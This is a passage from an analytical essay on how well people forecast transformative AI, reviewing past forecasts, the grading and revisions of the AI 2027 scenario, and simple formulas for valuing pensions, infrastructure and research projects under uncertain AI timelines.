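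Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around releases of closed models and rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This would make sense if investors expected open models to spread the gains from AI more widely. An investor who believed that would need to forecast both who will own AI and when it will arrive before deciding whether interest rates were too low.

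## How earlier forecasts turned out, and whether such change can be forecast at all

Surveys, forecasting panels and bond prices are worth consulting only if people can forecast this kind of change at all. Two well-known arguments suggest they can't, and there are enough old forecasts to check how well people have done.

### Two arguments from principle

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends heavily on what people discover. He reasoned that nobody can predict a future discovery, since anyone who could describe it today would already have made it.

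If human-level AI needs an idea that nobody has had yet, this argument shows that a forecaster can't say what the idea is, but she might still be able to estimate when someone will have it. An engineer who extended Moore's law from 1975 to 1995 could not have designed a 1995 chip, but he would have got the number of transistors roughly right, because the industry behind the trend kept going. Von Foerster's population forecast, whose doomsday passed on 13 November 2026, failed because the process behind the trend had stopped.

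Popper's argument also counts against confident forecasts of gradual change. Anyone certain that researchers won't find the missing idea before 2050 is predicting future knowledge too.

Vinge thought that prediction fails once minds greater than human ones drive events. That doesn't rule out predicting when such minds will arrive, and Vinge gave a date himself. Some predictions might work even after they arrive. A novice playing a strong chess program can predict that she will lose, even though she can't predict its moves, because she knows that its programmers built it to win.

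Nobody knows what goals a superhuman AI would have. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland discussed a scenario he co-wrote at the AI Futures Project. He recalled giving the AI systems' goals in that scenario perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right, and said that any specific guess would be unlikely to be correct. A pension fund might therefore get a useful estimate of when a transition will begin, but have almost no idea what its members' money will buy afterwards.

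Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute over AI's future depends more on how people read history than on what they know about AI. They think three questions divide those who expect AI to transform society from those who doubt it: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead people can reasonably predict, and what path technology follows over the long run. They also distinguish people who consider the transformation inevitable, such as Kurzweil, from those who consider it only likely, such as Bostrom.

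In 1904, long before von Neumann's remark, the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated the doubling of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration". He later applied the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Fisher and Severini are right that technical knowledge doesn't settle the matter, since people who know AI equally well disagree about it. But they wrote in January 2025, before AI companies had published much about AI's effect on their own research. Naam's dispute with other forecasters over the length of tasks AI can complete is partly about measurements, and better data would narrow it regardless of their views on history.

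### Long-range forecasts that somebody checked

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, is one of the most respected works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. In 2002, Richard Albright asked eight experts from a range of fields to rate each forecast independently on a five-point scale, from "Bingo" for a remarkable success to "What?" for a baffling prediction. He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay", the second-best grade, or higher (Muehlhauser 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*).

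About 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The four highest-rated were cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and many uses for lasers. The worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so it is hard to say whether 45% shows skill. But Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident, because they wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. He considers a more generous reading, in which they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, but the book also describes 25 "less likely" innovations as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one correspond to a probability of 83%, so the innovations on the main list should have been more likely than that.

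Kurzweil's record depends a lot on who scores it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 127, or 86%, entirely or essentially correct. When Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book, they judged about as many right as wrong. Volunteers later judged more than half of the book's predictions for 2019 false. Being right about half the time is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, but planners should not rely on the 86% figure.

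In *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of human-level AI with usable dates. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made, and experts' dates were similar to non-experts'. Forecasters may choose dates that are close enough to be interesting but too far away to be proved wrong soon. The sample may also make forecasters in general look more optimistic than they were, because someone who thought AI was two centuries away had little reason to publish a date.

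Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century failed. In 1993, Vinge forecast greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, a period that had not yet ended in November 2026. If such intelligence arrives before 2031, he will have predicted it up to 37 years ahead, though with a range 25 years wide.

These examples are too few and too often vague to show how far ahead people can forecast. Muehlhauser reached much the same conclusion about forecasting in general in *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019). Most old forecasts were too imprecise to score or lacked probabilities, and it was hard to know how difficult the questions had been. Past failures are therefore good evidence against forecasters' stated confidence, but weaker evidence that long-range forecasting is impossible.

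### Errors of caution

AI forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "Bio Anchors" model estimated when companies would be able to afford the computing power needed to train transformative AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, her forecasts of companies' spending and of computing power per dollar were close. But she expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, a 30% annual gain multiplies efficiency by 3.7, and a 200% annual gain by 243.

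Popper might have expected this pattern, since money and hardware were fairly predictable and new ideas were not. But Cotra wrote at the time that she had done very little research on algorithmic trends, so the mistake may reflect insufficient work on one estimate more than the limits of forecasting.

Human forecasters made similar mistakes about tests of AI. In July 2022 Lifland wrote that he and the crowd of forecasters had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a later error. A forecaster had expected that, when results were easy and cheap to check, AI could handle software tasks about four times as long as those in METR's tests. The actual figure was around 20 times.

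Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public were the most cautious, experts did better but still underestimated the pace, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that when leaders predicted something within six months, it usually took between six and 18 months. He includes himself among those who underestimated the pace, which makes the exercise more credible, but 18 months of fast progress can't show how well the same people would forecast over 20 years.

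In a survey about 2025, forecasters expected AI to solve 88% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by the end of the year, but the best score was 81%. The same forecasters predicted only about half of the revenue that AI companies earned. Moving everyone's dates a few years earlier or later would not have corrected both errors, because the forecasters were too optimistic about one measure and too cautious about the other. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* also reports that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores.

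### AI 2027

AI 2027 is unusual among singularity forecasts because it made many specific predictions about the near future. The AI Futures Project published it in April 2025 as a story, in short steps, about a fictional AI company, OpenBrain. In the story, AI takes over all of the company's programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year.

Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, when AI could barely add single digits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years that followed. This is some evidence that people can predict what will happen several years ahead, though Scott Alexander, who made that assessment, helped write AI 2027.

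When *AI 2027* was published, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, though many readers took the title as a confident prediction. The year 2027 was closer to the mode, the single most likely year. If a forecaster gives 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each later year, 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still a 55% chance that AGI comes after 2029. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes several newspapers for comparing the old mode with a new median and so exaggerating how far the forecasts had moved.

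Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published the first public grading of the AI 2027 scenario, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The leading company reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025 instead of June. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.

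The 65% depends on how the predictions are combined. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of forecast curve for comparison also mattered. METR's time horizon at 80% success had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the project's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's published graph, which contained an error.

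Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mostly from test scores and data-centre construction. By the project's own estimate, AI's boost to research was only 17% of what the story had predicted by then. The objection was serious because this boost causes the intelligence explosion in the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo explained that they had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start.

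They raised the overall grade to about 75% in July, and to between 70% and 90% in August. Some of that increase may have come from changing which predictions were graded. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August grading dropped older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, where progress had been surprisingly slow. It also counted one of the story's political predictions as clearly wrong, since China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

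Naam's assessment in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is harsher. Under the original task-length curve, AI would complete tasks of several months by late 2026. He calculates that this is more than 100 times as long as the tasks it could do reliably in real research work. But the curve was a forecast for METR-style test tasks, and it came with a warning that real work might be different. His comparison is therefore better evidence against using the curve to plan a workforce than against the forecast itself.

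### How the dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its members' past median AGI forecasts, so their revisions are easy to follow. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
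| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In 2021 the two forecasters' dates were 31 years apart, but by April 2025 the gap was three years. Both then moved their dates later, and after that both moved them earlier. They work with the same model and the same data, so their agreement should reassure planners less than agreement between independent sources would.

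Kokotajlo's dates also show how a forecast can recede. In December 2022 he expected AGI in about four and a half years, and in January 2026, after three years of rapid progress, he expected it in almost five.

Forecasts across the whole field had shifted in a similar way. Wiblin (2026) recalls that forecasts of short timelines spread through the AI world in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By late 2025, people's forecast dates were later than they had been before those models came out.

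In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the model behind AI 2027. The new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. A significant reason was that the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The AI Futures Project began moving its forecasts earlier again in April 2026. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought. Kokotajlo also reduced the task length he thought automated coding would require from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At one doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The modelling was careful,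 but his forecast still depended partly on his impression of one product.

By August, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the project was using three methods to forecast when automated coding would arrive, based on time horizons, revenue, and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from all three, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The project acknowledged that its members might have unconsciously chosen inputs that favored their existing views, though they had mostly tried not to look at the results first. The three methods also shared much of the same model, so an error in the shared part could affect all of them.

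### The November revision

Less than three months later, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In February, this measure had been the furthest behind the AI 2027 scenario, and it was now five months ahead. Even Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the most aggressive one, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

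On 10 November, all the authors forecast that a *superhuman AI researcher* would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

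They used several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The August model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's boost to research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's chart of automated research tasks | late 2027 |
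| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The dates are close together, but most of the methods rely on data from one company over roughly one year. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or if METR's 80% is too high, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

Another problem with the first row is that the runs matching METR's estimate are the few in which the model happened to produce very fast progress. If the model is sound, those runs show what usually follows a fast start. If it failed because it is missing something, they may be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model failed but could not reach a strong conclusion.

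One surprise doesn't prove that a model is bad. A forecaster who predicts 25 quantities should expect about one of them to land in a range she gave a 4% chance. But AI's effect on research matters more than most quantities, because it determines how quickly everything else in the model happens.

Suppose the forecasters had been 90% confident in the model and had given a speed-up this large a 30% chance if the model was wrong. The chance that the model was right and the speed-up would happen was then 0.9 × 0.04, or 3.6%. The chance that the model was wrong and the speed-up would happen was 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%. After seeing the speed-up, their confidence in the model should have fallen to 3.6 / (3.6 + 3), or about 55%.

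The calculation assumes the speed-up estimate is correct, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall multiple were as low as 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that smaller speed-up, it would have contributed a factor of only about 1.24, and the August model might not have been badly wrong.

Other informed people were also surprised. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that many of the November revisions corrected earlier failures to believe what the companies had been saying. But he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly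 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), most people in the community still expected the most extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

### How wide the range should be

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave full ranges for automated coding in August, three months before the revision.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
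|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The early ends of the ranges are within five months of one another, while the late ends are 40 years apart. The forecasters mostly agreed about how soon it could happen, but not about how long an unforeseen obstacle could delay it. The three medians don't show this disagreement, which matters far more to people planning a sea wall or an endowment than to people running a software company.

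Wide ranges held up better than point estimates in November. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, close to the early end of his August range for automated coding, an easier milestone. A planner who had prepared for his whole range would have had to change less than one who had planned only for his median.

In the two years to November 2026, Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI ranged from 2027 to 2035. A planner's range should be wider, because each median is only the middle of that forecaster's own range and both forecasters expect AGI sooner than most experts do. The expert panel gave a 40% chance by 2050, so the range should probably extend well past mid-century. The dates within it aren't equally likely, and the evidence from late 2026 is a good reason to put more weight on the next few years than a planner would have in 2025.

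Even a forecast that is right about the technology can give the wrong date if something else slows development. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its dates conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically possible, and it admits it had not made this clear before. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance of it arriving in 2027 is 45%. Planners need the overall chance, so they will have to estimate the chance of a slowdown themselves.

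AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* answers a pseudonymous critic who advised people to seek plans that would work under extreme uncertainty instead of trusting the project's model. It replies that the alternative to modelling is "vibes", and that using both is better than using vibes alone. The two positions are compatible. The August model turned out to be a poor guide to November, but because it produced a number, everyone could see how far off it was. A vague warning that AI might speed up research would have looked right whatever METR found.

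AI may make forecasting cheaper and better. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that specialised AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. About a year earlier, they had done much worse on conditional questions, and experts still thought them weaker than top human forecasters on those. Long-term planners often need conditional forecasts. For example, people planning a vaccine programme would want to know how much sooner a vaccine would arrive if AI took over AI research in 2028, and nobody could check the answer for years.

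## How a forecast changes the value of a long project

Someone planning a vaccine programme, a sea wall or a pension can use a forecast without being sure that it is right. She needs to estimate how likely a transition is to come before the project pays off, and how much of the benefit would be left if it did. Call the probability p and the *surviving share* s. With probability 1 − p she gets the full benefit, and with probability p she gets s times as much. She should therefore multiply the planned benefit by

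1 − p + ps

| Surviving share (s) | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Raising p from 5% to 90% cuts the value of a project in the top row by four fifths, but makes a project in the bottom row about two and a half times as valuable. A planner who cancelled every long-term project because of a forecast that the singularity will come early would cancel some just as they became more worthwhile. The value changes by p × (s − 1), so s matters as much as p, although nearly all published forecasts are about p.

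A rough estimate of p is often enough to decide whether a project is worth doing. If s is 0.1, a project that would normally return twice its cost is worth doing if p is below about 56%. For a project that would normally return 1.2 times its cost, the limit is about 19%.

The right p depends on when the project pays off and what kind of change would affect it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance that AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs would exist by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He also gave even odds that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of reaching that level. If the length of this delay doesn't depend on when it starts, the chance that AI is doing half of knowledge-work jobs by the end of 2044 could be as low as 25%, while the chance that AI able to do 90% of them exists by then is nearly 75%. A project that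 suffers only when employers adopt AI therefore has a lower p than one that suffers as soon as capable AI exists.

### What makes the surviving share small or large

The surviving share, s, is small when a transition makes a project's result obsolete or very cheap. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, gives an example in One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation*. He and a game designer had built a game that helped teams generate ideas, and they were considering an improved version when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 was better than most people at generating ideas, so Mollick built a free AI tool that produces a few dozen in minutes. He concluded that they could have waited. But he also says he could not have built the AI tools without what he had learned from years of making games, so s was well above zero for him, even if it was close to zero for the planned new version.

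Some results, such as recordings of a language's last speakers, keep their value because nobody could produce them later. Scarcity can push s above 1, as it might for someone who owns land or minerals that machines can't replace. A result may also be worth far more than in ordinary times if people need it during the change itself, as workers who lose their jobs would need a reserve of money.

A transition that killed everyone would make s zero for every project whose benefits come after it. This would favour projects that pay off sooner, but it would not change the ranking of two projects that pay off at the same time.

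A planner who can't choose between two values of s can use their average. If 0.1 and 3 seem equally likely, the average is 1.55, and at p = 50% the project is worth about 1.3 times its planned value. A foundation with a hundred unrelated projects could reasonably rely on that figure. Someone with one pension should be more careful, because she has a 25% chance of getting a tenth of what she planned.

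### Benefits that arrive every year

Many projects pay off gradually, so a transition can interrupt them. A planner can allow for this with a *hazard rate*, the probability that a transition happens in a given year if it has not happened before then.

Suppose a planner discounts future benefits at 2% a year, so that a benefit next year counts about 2% less than the same benefit now. If the benefit is certain to continue, receiving 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.02, or 50. If there is also a 3% chance each year that a transition ends the benefit, next year's benefit counts about 5% less than this year's, and the stream is worth 1/0.05, or 20. A yearly risk that the benefit ends therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

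If a share s of the yearly benefit continues after the transition, the value of the stream is

(1 + hs/d) / (d + h)

where d is the discount rate and h is the hazard rate.

| Surviving share (s) | No hazard | 3% hazard | 20% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 23 | 9.1 |
| 3 | 50 | 110 | 141 |

At a 20% hazard, a project that keeps a tenth of its benefit after the transition is worth twice as much as one that keeps none. The formula assumes that the discount rate stays at 2% after the transition, which may be wrong if everyone becomes much richer.

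A hazard reduces the value of early benefits less than that of later ones. If a benefit lasts only ten years and nothing survives a transition, a 3% annual hazard reduces its value by 13%, compared with 60% for the perpetual stream.

However, the hazard rate is unlikely to be constant. Alexander's dates imply a yearly chance of transition of about 18% from June 2026 to the end of 2027, and about 6% from then until 2045. If the rate stayed at 6% after that, a benefit that lasted until the transition would be worth about 10 times its yearly value. It would be worth about 5 times its yearly value if the 18% rate lasted forever.

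Disagreement about the hazard rate also affects the stream's value. Suppose a planner thinks the rate is equally likely to be zero or 20%. The stream is worth 50 if the rate is zero and 4.5 if it is 20%, so its expected value is about 27. Using the average rate of 10% would give only about 8. Most of the expected value comes from the possibility that there will be no transition, which is why the late end of a forecast matters so much to an endowment.

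### When to start

Even if a project is worthwhile, a planner might get the result sooner by starting later. If technology keeps improving, a job that would take 30 years if started today might take ten if started a decade from now.

Suppose the speed of the work grows by 10% a year. Delaying a 30-year job by one year shortens the work by about three years, so it makes sense to wait. Once the job would take only eight years, another year's delay would shorten it by less than a year, so it makes sense to start.

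In general, let N be the number of years the job would take today, and let speed grow at a continuous rate g. Someone who waits t years will finish after

t + N × e^(−gt)

years. The finishing date is earliest when the remaining job would take 1/g years. If it would already take less than that, she should start at once. When speed doubles at regular intervals, 1/g is about 1.44 times the doubling time.

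The name "wait calculation" comes from Kennedy's *Interstellar Travel* (2006), which considers a voyage to Barnard's Star, six light years away. According to Centauri Dreams, a blog on interstellar flight, Kennedy started from a speed of 150 kilometres a second, at which the trip would take 12,000 years. Anyone leaving at that speed would expect a faster ship to overtake them, and later travellers would have the same worry, so perhaps nobody would ever leave. Kennedy called this the incentive trap, but he found that there is a best time to go, which Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes as in about 635 years, with a journey of 145 years.

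Kennedy gives this result for growth of about 1.4% a year, but it fits the rule only if speed grows at about half that rate, doubling every century. Waiting 690 years instead would cut the voyage to 100 years, but the travellers would arrive about ten years later.

In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) found that top vehicle speeds had doubled every 15 years from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 spacecraft. At that rate, waiting for a faster vehicle no longer helps once a trip would take less than about 22 years, and Kennedy's travellers would reach Barnard's Star about 160 years from now instead of 780. Heller warns that small errors in the growth rate change the answer dramatically, and he doesn't claim that the trend will continue.

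The rule is more practical for computing. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999) works it out, assuming that the computing power a given budget can buy doubles every 18 months. Any calculation that would take less than about 26 months should start at once. One that would take 41.2 months on today's machines should wait a year, because it would then take 26 months on a new computer and finish about three months sooner.

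*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) applies the same reasoning to AI companies, which have to decide how long to train a model before a fixed deadline. A company that starts later has less time but can buy better chips and use better algorithms. In an update, Epoch AI put the longest worthwhile run at 8.6 months, assuming that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and computing power per dollar rises by 35%.

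| Type of job | Time for speed to double | Longest job worth starting now |
|---|---|---|
| Interstellar voyage (Kennedy) | 100 years | about 144 years |
| Interstellar voyage (Heller) | 15 years | about 22 years |
| Large computation (Gottbrath and colleagues) | 18 months | 26 months |
| Training an AI model (Epoch AI) | about 6 months | 8.6 months |

Actual training runs only partly support the last row. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* found that past runs fell within all but the shortest of the length limits calculated in 2022, but the data did not support the underlying account of how researchers decide when to start. A planner can still use the rule as advice, even if companies don't follow it.

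For most projects the rule applies only to the part of the work that is getting faster. A study might need ten years of observations, which nobody can hurry, followed by ten years of analysis, which gets 20% faster each year. The analysis is worth postponing because it would take longer than 1/0.2, or five years, with today's tools, but the observations should start now. By the time they are complete, the analysis will take about 16 months, and the whole study will finish in a little over 11 years.

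### When waiting fails

Waiting can fail if progress stops or merely slows. The 1999 example assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, but Sevilla and colleagues used data in which it doubled every 2.46 years. At that pace, the researcher with a 41.2-month calculation who waited a year would finish about two months later than if she had started at once. *Simulations* (2012), which gives the same 26-month rule, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) expects a gradual slowdown and cautiously predicts another 20 years of high but declining growth.

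Progress may also depend on people not waiting for it. A commenter on Centauri Dreams points out that if everyone put off buying a computer until next year's model, the sales that pay for better computers would collapse. One astronomer can wait because chip makers will keep improving computers without her, but if all the builders of starships waited, probably nobody else would develop the engines they need.

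The same commenter once ran a calculation for a year on a $100,000 machine. By the time of the discussion, a $400 home computer could have done it in under two hours. Even so, if he had not written and tested the program in 1982, he would have learned nothing that year. *Computational Asteroseismology* describes a similar case, in which a research group built a parallel computer to study stars. Processor speeds soon quadrupled, so a much smaller machine could have done the same work. But the group had already used its own for research that had not been feasible before.

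The wait calculation considers only the finishing date, so it leaves out what people gain along the way. It also assumes that a project can't use technology that appears after it has started. That is reasonable for a starship, because the travellers' technology stays the same once they leave (Kennedy, 2013), but it's usually wrong for a project on Earth. A commenter on Mollick's essay observes that a team already at work can adopt each new AI model and apply it to the data and understanding the team has built up.

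Sevilla and colleagues estimate that if AI companies' budgets rise quickly but the companies can't add chips during a training run, the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, counting improvements in hardware but not in software. If they can add chips as the money comes in, the limit is 3.6 years, because starting early no longer means giving up the larger budget.

Kennedy argued against delaying a voyage in the hope of a breakthrough, because a single discovery was unlikely to change the overall rate of growth. Singularity forecasters expect a breakthrough that does change it. For example, a forecast might give a 50% chance that in five years AI will make it possible to do a 20-year job ten times as fast, and a 50% chance that nothing will change.

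| Plan | Years to finish if AI speeds up the work | Years to finish if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now with fixed methods | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Wait five years | 7 | 25 | 16 |
| Start now and upgrade if possible | 6.5 | 20 | 13.25 |

Starting with methods that can change is the best option, and waiting is better than starting with methods that can't. This comparison doesn't include money. A planner who waits can invest the budget in the meantime, and in the fast case she pays for two years of work instead of six and a half.

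### Keeping options open

A planner who can upgrade has an option, meaning the right to make a choice later, when she knows more. The right to stop is another option, and it can justify a project that would otherwise lose money.

Suppose a project costs 100 and will produce a benefit of 150, or only 15 if a transition comes first. If the chance of that is 50%, the expected benefit is 82.5, so committing all the money now loses 17.5 on average. But the planner may be able to spend 20 on a first stage and decide three years later whether to spend the other 80. If she will know by then whether a transition will come first, she will stop half the time and lose 20, and finish half the time and gain 50, for an average gain of 15.

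Three years of news will rarely be that conclusive. Suppose instead that her estimate of p is equally likely to move to 20% or 80%. At 20% the finished project is worth 123, so she completes it and gains 23. At 80% it's worth 42, less than the 80 she still has to spend, so she stops and loses 20. The average gain falls to 1.5, so if dividing the work into stages added even 2 to the cost, she should not start. The value of a staged commitment therefore depends heavily on how much the planner can expect to learn before the next payment.

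Sevilla and colleagues mention a related idea from finance, that people who are unsure about the future should avoid locking up money in long projects. This is sensible when they can keep the cash and use it for something else, but it's bad advice when waiting removes an option. If a language's last speakers are old, for example, the planner keeps her options open by recording them now and leaving the dictionary until later.

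Zvi Mowshowitz applies a similar test to plans for AI. In November 2026 he argued that a good plan can't depend on the crucial events coming after 2027, but must still work, or have a fallback, if they do. A saver who spent everything in 2027 because she expected a transition would fail his test, as would a company that signed a 20-year contract it could not leave.

### Whether an explosion matters if progress is fast anyway

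In November 2026 the economics writer Noah Smith asked on Noahpinion whether an intelligence explosion was the right thing to argue about. He thinks that even at the present steady pace, AI will become superhuman in most fields within a fairly small number of years. His earlier date for godlike AI was 2040. He also doubts that a smooth rise in AI ability would affect the economy smoothly, so steady progress could feel much like an explosion. New technologies usually spread in bursts, he argues, because each one suddenly becomes worth adopting for some kind of work, raises productivity there quickly and then has little more to add.

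His argument holds for only some projects. Suppose an explosion would cause a transition at the start of 2028, steady progress would cause one at the start of 2040, and a tenth of any benefit after the transition survives. The table does not include discounting.

| Planned benefit | Benefit with a transition in 2028 | Benefit with a transition in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 2027 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 in 2035 | 10 | 100 |
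| 100 in 2055 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 a year from 2030 to 2059 | 30 | 120 |

Smith is right that the difference between the earlier and later forecasts doesn't matter for a project that delivers all its benefits in 2055, since the transition comes first under both. It also doesn't matter for a project that ends in 2027, before either transition. But it determines almost the whole value of a project due in 2035, which falls between the two forecast dates. It also matters a great deal for a long project with yearly benefits, which would deliver ten years of benefits before the later transition and none before the earlier one.

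Smith makes a similar argument about slowing AI down. Halving the pace of progress might delay an explosion from 2032 to 2037, which he calls "small potatoes" for people who expect a catastrophe. But those five years would let a project due in 2035 deliver its full benefit instead of a tenth of it.

The surviving share, s, may also differ between the two cases. If a transition took until 2040, the owner of a long project would have 12 more years to redesign or sell it. In an explosion, the transition might settle the project's outcome before the planner in the staged example reached her second decision. Using the same s in both columns therefore probably understates how much the speed of the change matters, even for a project due in 2055.

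Smith's own earlier writing gives reason to doubt that s would be as low as a tenth. In July 2026 he argued on Noahpinion that superhuman AI had already arrived, yet people still commuted, sat at computers and collected paychecks much as before. If he was right, AI can surpass humans without destroying the value of most long projects. A planner whose project will deliver its results in 2055 would then learn more from studying what could make them obsolete than from choosing between the 2028 and 2040 forecasts.

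## Savings, infrastructure, climate and long research programmes

Different things could make a pension, a sewer and a collection of frozen blood samples obsolete. Three forecasts cover most of the range: a transition by about 2030, one around 2050, and none this century. The first roughly matches what the AI Futures Project expected in November 2026, the second matches the forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and governments base their budgets on the third.

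### How much to save for retirement

A young person who stops saving because of a wrong forecast can mostly make up the loss later. Suppose a 30-year-old plans to save the same amount every year until she is 67, and her savings grow by 4% a year after inflation. If she stops for five years and no transition comes, she will have 23% less at 67. Saving 30% more in each remaining year would make up for it. A 55-year-old on the same plan would lose only 9% by stopping for five years, but she would have to save 90% more in each of the seven years she had left.

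The usual argument for saving less, that people expect to be much richer soon, holds only if the saver becomes richer, not just the economy. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider the question for the United States as a whole. A country expecting faster growth might save less so that people alive now share in the gains, or save more because investments will earn higher returns. They conclude that this kind of theory doesn't settle whether a government should borrow more or less.

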